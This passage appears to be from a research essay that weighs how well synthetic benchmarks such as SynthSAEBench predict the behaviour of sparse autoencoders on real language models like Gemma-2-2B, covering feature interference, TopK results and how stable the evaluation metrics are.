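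This reply works only if the artificial case is at least as easy as the real one, and in some respects it isn't. Random directions in a space of 100 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.10 with each other, compared with 0.02 in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304. Korznikov and colleagues' features therefore interfere with each other about five times as much as the same number would in a real model. The SynthSAEBench paper estimates that its features overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. An autoencoder could fail either test because of this overlap and still do better on a real model.

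A failure is stronger evidence against a method when another method succeeds on the same data. TopK's 99.9% shows that the problem with equally common features was solvable, so the other three designs' failures there were avoidable. The linear classifiers' 0.974 is similar evidence for SynthSAEBench, though the classifiers had labels and the autoencoders didn't. Korznikov and colleagues offer no such check for the version with rare features, so it's harder to say how much of that failure was avoidable.

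Success on artificial data is weaker evidence. Korznikov and colleagues concluded that TopK's advantage didn't carry over to Gemma-2-2B, because frozen versions of TopK scored nearly as well as the trained one. But they also argue that these scores can't be used to tell whether an autoencoder has learned real features. If so, the scores don't show that TopK failed to learn them, and its success on artificial data may or may not carry over.

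The choice of artificial model can also change whether a test appears reliable. Chanin repeated the audit on three variants of SynthSAEBench in which features fired more often, less often, or with more varied strength. Among the trained autoencoders, SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across the variants, and sparse probing's ranged from 1.00 to 0.00. Each variant had only five trained autoencoders, so a few swaps in the ranking can shift these correlations a lot. Even so, an evaluator who had built only one variant could have accepted or rejected either test, depending on the variant.

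The best evidence that SynthSAEBench resembles a real model is that autoencoders behave similarly on both. In each case, Matryoshka autoencoders score well despite poor reconstruction, and supervised classifiers beat autoencoders. But the language-model results come from tests that use human categories, such as SAEBench, so SynthSAEBench's credibility depends on those categories. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest building artificial models on different assumptions about how networks represent concepts. Researchers could then compare how autoencoders train on each one with how they train on a language model. They could do the same for hierarchies, with one artificial model whose features form trees and another whose features can have several parents.
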